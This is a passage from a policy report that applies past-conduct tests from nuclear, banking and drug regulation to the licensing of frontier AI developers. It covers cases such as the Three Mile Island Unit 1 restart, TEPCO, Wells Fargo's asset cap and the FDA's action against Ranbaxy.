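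The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which allowed the restart, describes how the evidence kept growing. In August 1981 a licensing board was about to give the management a favourable report when the NRC's staff disclosed that they were investigating two senior operators for cheating on their licence examinations. The board reopened that part of the case. In July 1982 it again found in favour of a restart, but it imposed four conditions on the training programme:

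- independent auditors would examine the programme during a two-year probation;
- the company would set standards for its instructors;
- managers would make surprise visits to classes and tests;
- staff would regularly check examination answers for signs of cheating.

The Commission later criticized the company for being slow, in a few instances, to admit that operators had cheated and to discipline them.

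The falsified leak records came from Unit 2. Harold Hartman, an operator there before the accident, said that staff had manipulated tests of how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system, and had falsified or destroyed records because the results exceeded the permitted limit. A grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison. The company pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others, and a federal court entered the convictions in February 1984.

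The company had also given the NRC inaccurate and incomplete answers about violations connected with the accident. The NRC's staff accepted that Richard Parks, an engineer for the contractor Bechtel, had suffered discrimination after raising safety concerns about the clean-up of Unit 2. In a July 1984 review of the whole history, the staff wrote that if they had known of this pattern during the original hearings, they would probably have concluded that Metropolitan Edison failed the safety standard. They still found GPU Nuclear acceptable, because they weighed the old company's misconduct against the new one's repairs and performance.

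The commissioners had to decide whether they had reasonable assurance that the company had enough character to run the plant safely and obey the rules. They took character to mean candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow regulations and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They would consider only conduct with a rational connection to safe operation, and said they would generally look at the whole pattern of conduct, including what the company had done to correct it.

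On May 29, 1985, the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart. The majority relied above all on changes of staff. Eight of GPU Nuclear's 12 most senior employees had joined the group after the accident, and 3 of the other 4 had never been involved with Metropolitan Edison. Of 435 key staff, 335 had joined after the accident or come from other parts of the group. The company had moved its president to non-nuclear work, appointed three outside directors to oversee safety, and increased its training staff from 7 to 55. The majority found no persuasive evidence that anyone now in charge had taken part in the wrongdoing. The misconduct before the accident was more than six years old, and the company responsible for it no longer ran the plant.

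The legal position also helped GPU Nuclear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed Unit 1 with an emergency order, and the law required it to lift the order once it had resolved the concerns that prompted it. GPU Nuclear already held a licence, whereas Houston Lighting and Power was asking for one. The commissioners lifted the order while a board was still considering whether Herman Dieckamp, GPU's president, had misled a congressman about the accident. Dieckamp had written that no evidence showed anyone had recognized a sudden rise in pressure as a sign of damage to the reactor core. The Commission said it would act if the board found wrongdoing, but it ruled out closing the plant.

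James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, thought the majority had avoided the main question, which was why the same company kept breaking rules. In his view they had looked at each offence separately, accepted the transfer of whoever was responsible, and declared the matter closed. He called this "out of sight, out of mind", and pointed out that some of the people the company had transferred still worked at Unit 1. The Commission didn't know exactly who had falsified the leak records or how far up the responsibility went, so it couldn't know whether the right people had gone.

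Asselstine also had evidence against the new management. NRC investigators had confirmed Parks's complaints about safety procedures during the clean-up, and similar violations had since occurred there. GPU Nuclear had struggled to show that its electrical equipment would survive a serious accident. After the accident at Unit 2, Asselstine expected the company to lead the industry on this, but he called it "the worst performer in the nation". He concluded that it had not shown that it was fit to hold a licence, though he thought further hearings might change that.

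Frederick Bernthal voted for the restart but criticized how his colleagues had reached the decision. He would have held more hearings, mainly for public confidence. He also pointed to an inconsistency in the case against GPU. The same management ran another reactor, Oyster Creek, and no commissioner had ever seriously tried to close it. If GPU's character was so bad, the company should have been just as dangerous at Oyster Creek. Bernthal suspected that the doubts about integrity were based more on mistrust than on fact.

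Bernthal's point is a good one, although it could equally be a reason to examine Oyster Creek. Asselstine and the majority disagreed about whether a bad record belongs to a company or to its people. Research on financial advisers and shipping firms suggests that some misconduct follows individuals and some persists in the company. The majority had good evidence that most of the people had been replaced. But if replacing whoever was to blame always settles the matter, a company can clear its record again and again. The violations during the clean-up were also a reason to think that something besides the old staff was wrong.

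Asselstine also complained that the company had dealt with the cheating only when the issue threatened to delay the restart. This makes the repairs weaker evidence of good character. But it also suggests that the record test gave the company an incentive to improve, since it improved its training when permission to restart depended on doing so.

The NRC's staff had once proposed limiting the reactor to 25% power and inspecting it around the clock, apparently in part because of doubts about the operators' integrity. The majority declined to impose either measure on the basis of those doubts, but did require a gradual increase in power and extra supervision because the reactor had stood idle for six years. Asselstine wanted 25% power for at least six months, inspectors present day and night for at least a year, and a company director chosen by the Commission from outside the nuclear industry.

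By then the case had taken more than 155 days of hearings, with 13 parties. GPU Nuclear said that each further month of delay would cost its customers $6.7 million. Questions about character caused only part of the delay, because corrosion in the steam generators had also required long repairs. In a filing in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records, opponents of the restart argued that the commissioners had never seriously considered refusing it, and that each time they prepared to approve it, new misconduct came to light and stopped them.

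Unit 1 restarted in October 1985 and ran until 2019 without a serious accident. This doesn't prove that the majority was right, because a careless operator would probably have avoided one too.

### TEPCO and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The closest precedent for judging a frontier AI company on its record comes from Japan, where the nuclear regulator had to decide whether a company responsible for a catastrophe could run other reactors. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. It also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, on the opposite coast. TEPCO's record was already poor before the accident, because it had admitted in 2002 to falsifying inspection records at its reactors.

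When TEPCO applied to restart Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviewed the reactors' design, as it did for every operator. In 2017 it also questioned TEPCO's managers about whether the company was fit to run them. It approved the design that December but required TEPCO to write its verbal assurances into the plant's safety rules, which the regulator can enforce. These commitments included finishing the clean-up at Fukushima and not putting profit ahead of safety. The regulator approved the rules in October 2020.

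A month earlier, a TEPCO employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the plant's central control room. The incident became public in January 2021, and the regulator then found that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken in several places without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company couldn't operate any of the reactors. The regulator had therefore found TEPCO fit while serious security failures were under way, and the company's binding commitments hadn't prevented them. The regulator's inspections after approval did more to protect the public than those commitments.

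The regulator lifted the bar in December 2023 after further inspections and another review of TEPCO's fitness. The company still needed political consent, which the governor of Niigata prefecture gave in November 2025. TEPCO restarted Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, its first reactor restart since the Fukushima accident. It soon shut the reactor down because of an alarm in the control-rod equipment, and restarted it in February.

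TEPCO, GPU Nuclear and Houston Lighting and Power all eventually got permission. Three famous cases can't show how often regulators refuse, and some companies that expected a refusal may never have applied. But each character inquiry still had consequences for the company. The two American companies replaced managers or contractors, GPU Nuclear and TEPCO accepted binding conditions, and the ban on moving fuel held TEPCO up for more than two and a half years.

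### Adjusting oversight after the licence

A regulator can reassess an operator's character over time. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed Unit 1 to restart, it ordered its staff to appraise the plant after six months and again after twelve, covering matters such as maintenance, training, security and emergency preparedness. The commission's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1986) covers the reactor's performance from September 1985 to January 1986.

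In 2000 the NRC replaced these periodic appraisals with a more predictable system, the Reactor Oversight Process. It grades inspection findings and figures on the plant's performance green, white, yellow or red by their importance for safety. A plant with only green results gets the standard programme of inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections and meetings with more senior officials, and if performance becomes unacceptable the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The NRC reduces the extra supervision as the operator corrects the problems.

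Japan introduced a similar system in 2020. Its regulator graded the security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa red and moved the plant into the fourth of five levels of supervision. When it lifted the ban in 2023, it returned the plant to the first level. Under such a system, the regulator uses the recent record at one plant, so it has less need to decide what kind of company it is dealing with. It also learns about problems sooner than if it waited for the next application.

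### How far the comparison with AI holds

Asselstine's argument for caring about character applies well to AI. The NRC could check only a small part of what happened at a plant, so it depended on the company for accurate and timely information. A regulator of frontier AI would depend on developers at least as much. It could also easily adapt the board's separate questions from the South Texas case, asking whether a developer's conduct was bad enough to disqualify it regardless of what it had since corrected and, if not, whether the corrections were sufficient.

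But nuclear regulators could compare a company's conduct with detailed engineering standards. When investigators doubted the concrete at South Texas, engineers could test it. Bernthal could judge the technical safety of Unit 1 by comparing it with similar reactors that the NRC already allowed to run. Frontier AI has few such standards, so it is harder to tell whether a developer has violated good practice or whether it has fixed the problem.

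Nuclear regulators also have people on site. In 1985 the NRC had an office at Three Mile Island with 11 professional staff, whose main tasks included monitoring the damaged reactor. No American law permanently stations government inspectors at AI companies in this way. The private inspectors proposed in the FRONTIER Act would come closest, but only for the largest developers. The NRC adjusts its supervision to recent performance, which would be difficult for an AI regulator without regular inspections.

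The greatest difference between nuclear and AI licensing is probably the pace of change. After six years of hearings, Unit 1 was still much the same reactor and could still produce useful electricity. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such hearings ended, and by then its developer might have released a dozen successors or fallen behind its competitors. An AI regulator that wanted to consider a developer's record would have to keep its assessment up to date between models, so that most of the work was done before the developer applied to train or release the next one.

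## Judging managers and owners: banking

Bank supervisors already keep this kind of assessment up to date. Much of it concerns the people who run and own a bank, because a dishonest manager can do great damage before any loss appears in the accounts. Supervisors apply a fit-and-proper test of honesty, competence and financial soundness when somebody takes a senior post or buys a large stake, and they can repeat it when new facts emerge.

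### How the test works

Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has decided who may sit on the boards of the euro area's largest banks. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) covers executive directors, who manage the bank, and non-executive directors, who oversee them. Where national law provides for it, the ECB also assesses people such as the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control. European law also requires a supervisor's approval before anyone acquires 10% or more of a bank.

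The bank assesses its own candidate first and sends the ECB an application with a CV and a questionnaire. Candidates must disclose all relevant legal and regulatory proceedings to the best of their knowledge. If they can't produce a document the ECB requests, they must explain why.

The ECB then considers five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time available for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the right skills. It normally presumes that a candidate with enough years in relevant posts is experienced enough, and it looks more closely at anyone with fewer years. Under European guidelines, candidates are also presumed to be of good repute unless there are objective grounds for doubt.

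The *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out three criteria for judging staff: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Under the first, the FCA considers convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, disciplinary action and whether the person has been candid with regulators. A conviction doesn't automatically exclude anyone. The FCA considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, whether it is relevant to the job and whether the person has reformed.

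A lack of candour with the regulator can be enough to get a manager banned. In 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA concluded that the letter was misleading and that Staley had been reckless in approving it. It banned him from senior posts in finance, and a tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. The FCA based its case on the letter rather than on the relationship itself.

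In the United States, a company that wants to acquire a bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval under the Bank Holding Company Act. The Fed must consider the competence, experience and integrity of the company's officers, directors and principal shareholders. Other statutes require checks on anyone who buys control of a bank and on the managers of a bank that applies for deposit insurance. Since most banks want to grow, these rules give their managers a reason to keep a good record.

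### Pending cases and negative findings

A serious case against a manager can take years to reach a final judgment. Supervisors who wait for one may leave a dishonest person in charge of a bank, but acting on every accusation would let anyone with a grudge end a banker's career.

The ECB deals with this by separating the facts from the question of guilt. It treats its assessment as preventive and distinct from criminal or administrative proceedings, so it doesn't have to wait for a verdict. The law firm Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* explains that a pending case can lead to a reassessment if it concerns important facts for which the manager's direct responsibility is already clear, or if the facts are sufficiently well established despite a pending appeal. For example, a director appealing a penalty for signing a false report may not dispute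 having signed it. New facts about compliance with money-laundering rules always trigger a reassessment.

The bank reviews the new facts first and reports its conclusion. If the ECB considers the facts important and thinks they seriously affect the person's suitability, it can take a formal decision. A negative decision bars the person from taking up the post, and in extreme cases the ECB can remove someone who already holds it.

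The ECB can also approve a candidate with conditions or obligations. According to the law firm Chetcuti Cauchi Advocates, the most common conditions include training, giving up an outside directorship and a probationary period. The ECB also commonly requires candidates to keep it informed about pending legal proceedings. An approved director with an unresolved case therefore remains under review, which is often more sensible than treating the person as guilty or cleared.

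The system's weak point is that it relies on banks to report bad news. The law requires them to notify supervisors of new facts that could affect a director's suitability. But in 2021 the ECB received few such notifications and learned most new facts from other sources. An AI regulator would probably have the same difficulty and would need information from courts, whistleblowers and other regulators as well.

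### Separating an owner from a bank

A regulator that objects to an owner doesn't always have to force a sale. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Formation of a Savings and Loan Holding Company* (2026) concerns Stephen Calk, the former chief executive of The Federal Savings Bank in Chicago. In 2021 a jury convicted him over $16 million in loans he approved while seeking a job in a presidential administration. American law bars people with certain convictions from controlling a bank or taking part in its affairs without a regulator's consent, but Calk still owned 52.3% of the bank's parent company.

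Calk proposed moving the shares into an irrevocable trust, where an independent trustee would vote them. Calk would have no influence over the trust or the bank but would remain the trust's only beneficiary. The advocacy publication Inner City Press objected, asking whether a trust changed anything when the owner was a convicted felon. The Fed reviewed the trustee's experience and the bank's compliance record, and in May 2026 its seven governors unanimously approved the plan.

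The trust addresses the danger that Calk would misuse the bank again, provided that the trustee is independent. It does much less to deter other owners, because Calk still benefits financially from the bank. It also leaves the bank's conduct unchanged, since the trust told the Fed that the transfer would not change the bank's managers or policies. Six weeks before the approval, the bank had agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement with its regulator, over certain refinancing loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The regulator will continue to supervise the corrections under the new ownership.

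### Whose record counts?

In the Three Mile Island case, the commissioners disagreed about whether to attribute a bad record to the company or to its people. Banking regulators examine both. For AI, a workable rule would be to count past conduct against an applicant if its frontier AI work will be controlled by the people who controlled that conduct or governed by the internal systems that allowed it.

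Under this rule, a parent company's record usually counts, because the parent appoints the developer's directors and controls its budget. A subsidiary's record counts against its parent if the parent directed the conduct or failed to supervise it. Selling the subsidiary shouldn't end the parent's responsibility. In February 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) ended a 2011 order against Wells Fargo over mortgage lending at a former subsidiary. Regulators also need to look beyond the company named in a judgment, because some companies have arranged for a shell subsidiary to plead guilty.

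An acquirer takes on the staff and systems of the company it buys, so it should take on the company's record too. Otherwise a developer could clear its record through a merger. If the acquirer has a good record and replaces the managers and systems that caused the harm, the regulator can treat that as a fix and check whether it worked.

Founders and senior recruits bring the record of their own decisions, but not of everything their former employers did. The ECB makes a similar distinction when it assesses how far a board member was individually accountable for a bank's failings. A junior engineer who worked at a careless developer may have had no say in its decisions, and may have left because of them. When the people responsible for misconduct leave a company, they take their personal records with them, but the company still has to explain why it failed to stop the misconduct.

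Suppose two companies apply for permission to build frontier AI. The first is a 20-year-old social media company that has lost several privacy cases. Last year it hired 200 researchers with clean records and opened an AI laboratory. The second is a one-year-old company with no violations, whose founders used to manage an older AI developer. While they were there, somebody overruled a warning that the developer's model weights were poorly protected.

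A regulator would do better to find out who will make the important decisions than to look only at companies or only at the people building the models. Looking only at companies, it would worry about the first applicant and pass the second, while looking only at the people might lead it to do the opposite. The old cases count if the social media company's chief executive overruled its privacy staff and now sets the AI laboratory's release dates and security budget, assuming that privacy failures are relevant to AI at all. They count for less if the laboratory has its own security staff, an independent board and the power to delay a release.

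For the second company, the regulator needs to know who overruled the warning. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an ignored warning raised the probability of carelessness from 10% to 53%. If the founders overruled it, the estimate for them should be 53%. If somebody else did, and the warning is then no evidence about the founders, it should stay at 10%. A regulator that thinks the two equally likely should put it halfway between, at about 31%. The old developer's minutes and emails could show who was responsible, which would move the estimate to 53% or back to 10%. They might also show that the founders had issued the warning and resigned when their superiors ignored it, which would be evidence in their favour.

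The old developer would have to account for the same warning if it applied for permission. The regulator would assess the founders' judgment in one case and the company's procedures in the other, so this wouldn't be double counting.

### Wells Fargo's limit on growth

Misconduct at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, went well beyond a few dishonest managers. For years, branch staff faced aggressive sales targets, including a goal of selling each household eight products. Many met their targets by opening accounts without customers' permission, and some moved customers' money to fund them. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practices. A later review found up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts.

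The penalties came to less than 1% of the bank's profit that year, although the chief executive, John Stumpf, also lost his job over the scandal. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve imposed a much more serious restriction, barring the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion (Schroeder and Anand, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*, 2025). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls the punishment unprecedented. The bank could keep serving customers and making new loans, but once it reached the limit, it had to shrink one part of its business to expand another.

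The cap had no end date. To get it lifted, Wells Fargo had to make its board more effective and improve how it managed compliance and operational risks across the company. It also had to replace three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). An outside reviewer had to examine the improvements, and the Fed then made its own assessment. The original order required the outside review by September 2018, but the bank took far longer to satisfy the Fed. Stumpf's successor, a long-serving insider, left in 2019, and the bank hired Charlie Scharf from outside.

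On June 3, 2025, the Fed announced that Wells Fargo had met the conditions and could grow again. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) says the rest of the 2018 order would stay in force until the bank satisfied its remaining terms. The Fed ended those remaining terms in March 2026, after a second outside review, according to Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026). Wells Fargo once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, and American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that it now has one public order left.

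The cap was clearly expensive, though its exact cost is hard to establish. While Wells Fargo's assets stayed flat, those of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew by about 70%. That comparison exaggerates the cap's effect, because JPMorgan bought a failed bank in 2023 and Wells Fargo would have spent years repairing its controls anyway. The cap also hurt customers. In April 2020 the Fed relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

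It's also hard to tell how much the cap improved the bank. In a statement in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former vice chair for supervision, credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision, and said all three would have to continue. The bank had other reasons to reform, including penalties from other regulators and a new chief executive. The cap didn't stop every violation. In December 2022, the consumer protection regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, and some of that conduct had continued after 2018.

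Still, the cap gave Wells Fargo a stronger incentive than the fine had, because the bank couldn't end it by paying and fell further behind its competitors each year it remained. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep its existing models on the market but bar it from training larger ones. But the Wells Fargo cap lasted seven years, and AI changes much faster than banking. A developer that couldn't train larger models for even one year might fall permanently behind, so a cap meant to be temporary could amount to exclusion.

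### The case against reputation risk

Wells Fargo was penalized for what its staff had done. American supervisors also used to criticize banks over "reputation risk", the danger that the public would think badly of them, for example because they did business with unpopular customers. Supervisors stopped examining banks for this risk in 2025. In April 2026, the FDIC (2026), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a rule that bans such criticism, and it took effect on June 9.

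The rule covers harm to a bank's public image that has no clear and direct connection with its finances or operations. The two agencies may no longer use such harm as a reason to criticize a bank, even verbally, lower its rating, refuse its application for a licence or press it to drop a customer. Supervisors can still act if people fear that a bank is about to run out of money or can't withstand a cyberattack.

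The agencies argued that reputation risk was too subjective. Examiners had to guess how the public would react to a business decision, and the agencies had failed to explain to banks how to measure the risk. Examiners could also present their own political views as concern for a bank's image and push the bank to close the accounts of lawful businesses they disliked. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule*, FDIC chairman Hill (2026) accepted that a bank's reputation is critically important and that many institutions have failed after losing public confidence. But he thought that supervising reputation separately from risks such as bad loans did little to keep banks safe.

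Examiners already rate every bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market changes. The OCC also found that once it took those ratings into account, its separate ratings for reputation risk didn't help predict which banks would fail.

This is good evidence against a separate reputation rating, but a bank's past conduct could still be informative. The management ratings may already have captured any useful information in the reputation ratings. The OCC was also trying to predict failures, and a bank can harm millions of customers without failing. Wells Fargo remained profitable while its staff were opening unauthorized accounts.

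Some critics of the rule said that supervisors would lose an early warning of predatory practices and fraudulent-account scandals. The agencies replied that such conduct is still illegal and that they will still examine banks for it. The history of Wells Fargo mostly supports the agencies. A 2017 OCC review found that the agency's examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices but failed to follow them up properly. The examiners could have investigated those complaints without considering public opinion of the bank.

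Other critics blamed damaged reputations for the bank failures of spring 2023. The agencies answered that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which supervisors may still consider. Some also suggested keeping reputation risk in supervision and measuring it better, but the agencies said nobody had proposed a workable method.

Critics also suspect political motives behind the campaign against reputation risk. In October 2026, the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had adopted policies that disadvantaged customers because of their views or lawful businesses. Experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) suspected such motives behind the report and insisted that reputation risk was real. Even if they are right about the motives, the agencies' argument about subjectivity still applies, including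 to AI, where officials could use a developer's unpopularity as a pretext for retaliation.

### Reputation and proven conduct

Banking law still requires regulators to consider the "general character and fitness" of the managers when a bank applies for deposit insurance, and the integrity of anyone who wants to buy control of a bank. Under the new rule, regulators can't use those tests as a pretext for punishing unpopularity. The agencies list some signs of a pretext, including poorly supported claims and unexplained differences in how officials treat similar applicants.

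Barr's votes show that a regulator can reject reputation risk and still take past conduct seriously. In February 2026 the Fed proposed its own ban on reputation risk, and all seven governors, including Barr, voted for it (Federal Reserve, 2026). But Barr had opposed an earlier change that made it easier for large banks to qualify as "well managed", a status that helps them expand. He objected that the proposal would remove the presumption that banks will fix significant deficiencies, according to Reg Report's *Controversial rating framework easing ‘well-managed’ score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025). Michelle Bowman, his successor as vice chair for supervision, replied that a rating should reflect a bank's overall condition rather than an isolated weakness.

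The OCC and the FDIC went further in August 2026, when they told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past conduct (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The case against reputation risk doesn't justify these changes, because a deficiency that examiners have documented is a fact about the bank, whether or not the public has heard of it.

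The European tests are confusing here because they use "reputation" to mean something different. The draft *Joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (February 2026) have a chapter on "reputation, honesty and integrity". Under that heading, European supervisors consider evidence including convictions, regulatory penalties and pending cases. An American regulator could consider much of the same evidence under "integrity".

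An AI regulator could therefore count a court's finding that a developer had lied about a security test, while ignoring opinion polls and complaints from politicians. Press reports would need more care. If a newspaper reported that a developer had hidden a failed test, the regulator could demand the test results and question the staff involved. It would then base its decision on this evidence rather than on how much the story had damaged the developer's image.

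## Excluding proven wrongdoers: medicines

A company whose last drug injured patients can usually still apply to sell a new one, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each drug on the evidence about that drug.

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits. *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, lists the settlement among the biggest penalties in the industry. In 2011 Merck also agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA hadn't approved. The FDA kept approving Merck's products, including the vaccine Gardasil and the diabetes drug Januvia in 2006 and the cancer drug Keytruda in 2014. Refusing Keytruda because of Vioxx would have punished Merck but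 also deprived cancer patients of a drug that worked.

The FDA can separate the product from the company like this only while it can trust the company's data, because the company runs the trials, or pays someone else to, and sends in the results. If a company has lied about the tests of one drug, its record starts to matter, because the FDA has reason to doubt the company's results for its other drugs.

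### The generic drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that another company developed. Its manufacturer files an abbreviated application, which shows that the copy is equivalent to the original without large clinical trials. The FDA's decision therefore depends on a few tests and the manufacturer's production records.

In July 1988 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives began investigating corruption in the FDA's approval of generic drugs. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data.

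One of the companies was Bolar, on Long Island. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee minority staff's *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), Bolar substituted brand-name products for its own in tests it used to seek approval, notably for an antibiotic for urinary infections. Such a test compares the original drug with itself, so the copy is bound to look equivalent. Bolar also kept a second, false set of production records to show inspectors. In February 1991 it pleaded guilty to 20 criminal charges, and its penalty included $10 million in fines.

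### Suspending trust in a company's data

The FDA responded that year with what is now called the Application Integrity Policy, set out in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The policy applies when an applicant's attempt to subvert a review, for example through false statements or bribes, raises a significant question about whether its data are reliable. The FDA doesn't need a conviction to apply it. The agency investigates how far the problem extends and generally stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it finds out.

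If the FDA finds that fraudulent data make an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses the application or moves to withdraw an approval it has already given. The company then has to file a new application instead of correcting the data in the old one. The new application has to identify the earlier falsehoods, and the chief executive or another top official has to certify that it is accurate. Without this rule, a company could submit false data and replace them only if somebody noticed.

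The policy sets no fixed term. To regain the FDA's trust, the company has to cooperate with investigators and remove everyone involved from authority over matters the FDA regulates. It also has to bring in outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing. Any report they give the company should go to the FDA at the same time, so managers can't edit the findings first. The company then commits in writing to a plan to prevent the wrongdoing from happening again, and the FDA reinspects the company.

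How long firms stay on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* varies widely. Its revision history shows that Diagnostic Products Corporation got off after 18 months and Hill Dermaceuticals after ten years. Of the 11 firms still on it, 5 have gone out of business. The FDA hasn't added a firm since 2011. Fraud may have become rarer, or the agency may now prefer other tools, such as blocking imports.

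The policy is a much narrower record test than the nuclear regulators' inquiries into character, because the FDA only has to decide whether it can rely on what the company has submitted.

### Debarment

Congress went further in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which introduced debarment, a ban on applying. Under the U.S. Code's *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, the FDA must debar a company convicted of a federal felony for conduct related to the development or approval of a generic drug application. The company then can't submit such applications, or help anyone else submit them, for one to ten years. If its conduct within ten years of the ban leads to a second mandatory ban, that one is permanent. For misdemeanours and state felonies, the FDA may impose a ban of up to five years.

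The FDA must offer a company a hearing on disputed facts before debarring it, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The agency also can't start the process more than five years after the conviction.

A company can get a mandatory ban lifted after a year if changes in its ownership, management or operations have fully corrected the causes of the offence. Where relevant, audits must also show that its pending applications are free of fraud. It can return sooner if it shows that its board and senior managers neither authorized nor recklessly tolerated the crime, and that it has removed the people involved from drug development, disclosed everything promptly and limited the harm to the public.

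The rules for individuals are harsher. A person convicted of a federal felony related to the regulation of any drug can never again work in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application, unless the FDA later ends the ban.

Congress also allowed the FDA to act while a company is still under criminal investigation. The FDA can refuse to approve the company's generic drugs for up to 18 months if the agency itself finds bribery or a pattern of knowingly false statements, and there is a significant question about the application or its data. It must offer a hearing within ten days and decide within another 60 days whether to continue the refusal. If prosecutors bring charges, it can extend the refusal by up to 18 months.

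The minority staff found in 2008 that, despite all this, the FDA had never debarred a company. In more than 15 years it had debarred 71 people, 32 of them over the original scandal. A 2026 version of the FDA's list of current drug debarments includes more than 100 people, among them Bolar's co-founder, but no companies. The FDA's list of expired drug debarments has no companies either.

This is partly because the law leaves out most of the industry. If one company falsified data for a generic drug and another did the same for a brand-name drug, the FDA could ban only the first. But the agency has also spared companies that the law did cover. Copley, a manufacturer in Massachusetts, changed how it made four generic drugs without telling the FDA and falsified records to hide the changes. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 1997 and paid $10.65 million. The minority staff thought the case clearly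 met the test for debarment, but the FDA never proposed debarring Copley.

The staff blamed a lack of guidance and resources. For debarments since 2000, the FDA had taken more than three years on average to begin the process after a conviction. The agency gave different reasons in at least one case, when a congressman asked in 2000 why it hadn't debarred Flavine, a drug broker that had pleaded guilty over counterfeit ingredients. The FDA replied that the criminal penalties were a sufficient deterrent and that it normally debarred companies only for offences related to applications. The deterrence argument treats debarment as a punishment, but Congress also wanted it to protect the approval process, and a fine doesn't make a company's next set of data more reliable.

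### Ranbaxy

The Indian company Ranbaxy, once a major supplier of generic drugs to the United States, went through almost every stage of this system.

Ranbaxy's problems began with stability tests, which measure how long a drug keeps its strength and quality. A manufacturer stores samples under controlled heat and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Florence, Luce and colleagues (2013), in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, add that the company kept samples awaiting tests in a refrigerator at four degrees Celsius, where most drugs deteriorate more slowly. Because of these practices, the results could not be used to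 set a reliable expiry date.

Consultants hired by Ranbaxy warned the company in 2003 and 2005 that two of its plants were breaking manufacturing rules. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, a batch of its acne drug Sotret failed a test in January 2003, but the company kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager, filed a whistleblower lawsuit in April 2007.

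FDA inspectors found incomplete testing records at both plants in 2006. In September 2008 the agency blocked imports of 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs, and in February 2009 it applied the integrity policy to the company's plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India. The FDA (2009) announced that the plant had falsified data and test results, but said it had no evidence that the drugs on the market were substandard and advised patients to keep taking them. The agency acted because it couldn't trust the data, and it didn't wait for proof of injury.

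A consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, followed in January 2012. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* reports that the company had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that didn't exist. Ranbaxy had to hire outside experts to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up a separate office to check the reliability of its data. It also gave up the right to be the only generic seller of three drugs for their first 180 days on the market, and so lost some of the profit from applying first.

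On May 13, 2013, its subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The group paid $500 million: a $130 million criminal fine, a $20 million forfeiture and a $350 million civil settlement. Thakur received about $48.6 million.

Florence and colleagues wrote at the time that these convictions made debarment mandatory. Yet no company appears on the FDA's lists. The most likely reason is that the law requires a felony related to the development or approval of an application. Ranbaxy USA admitted to selling adulterated drugs, failing to report failed tests and lying in annual reports, all of which concerned drugs already on the market. The government had also accused Ranbaxy of putting false data in its applications, the kind of misconduct debarment was designed for, but it resolved those allegations through civil settlements, which aren't convictions.

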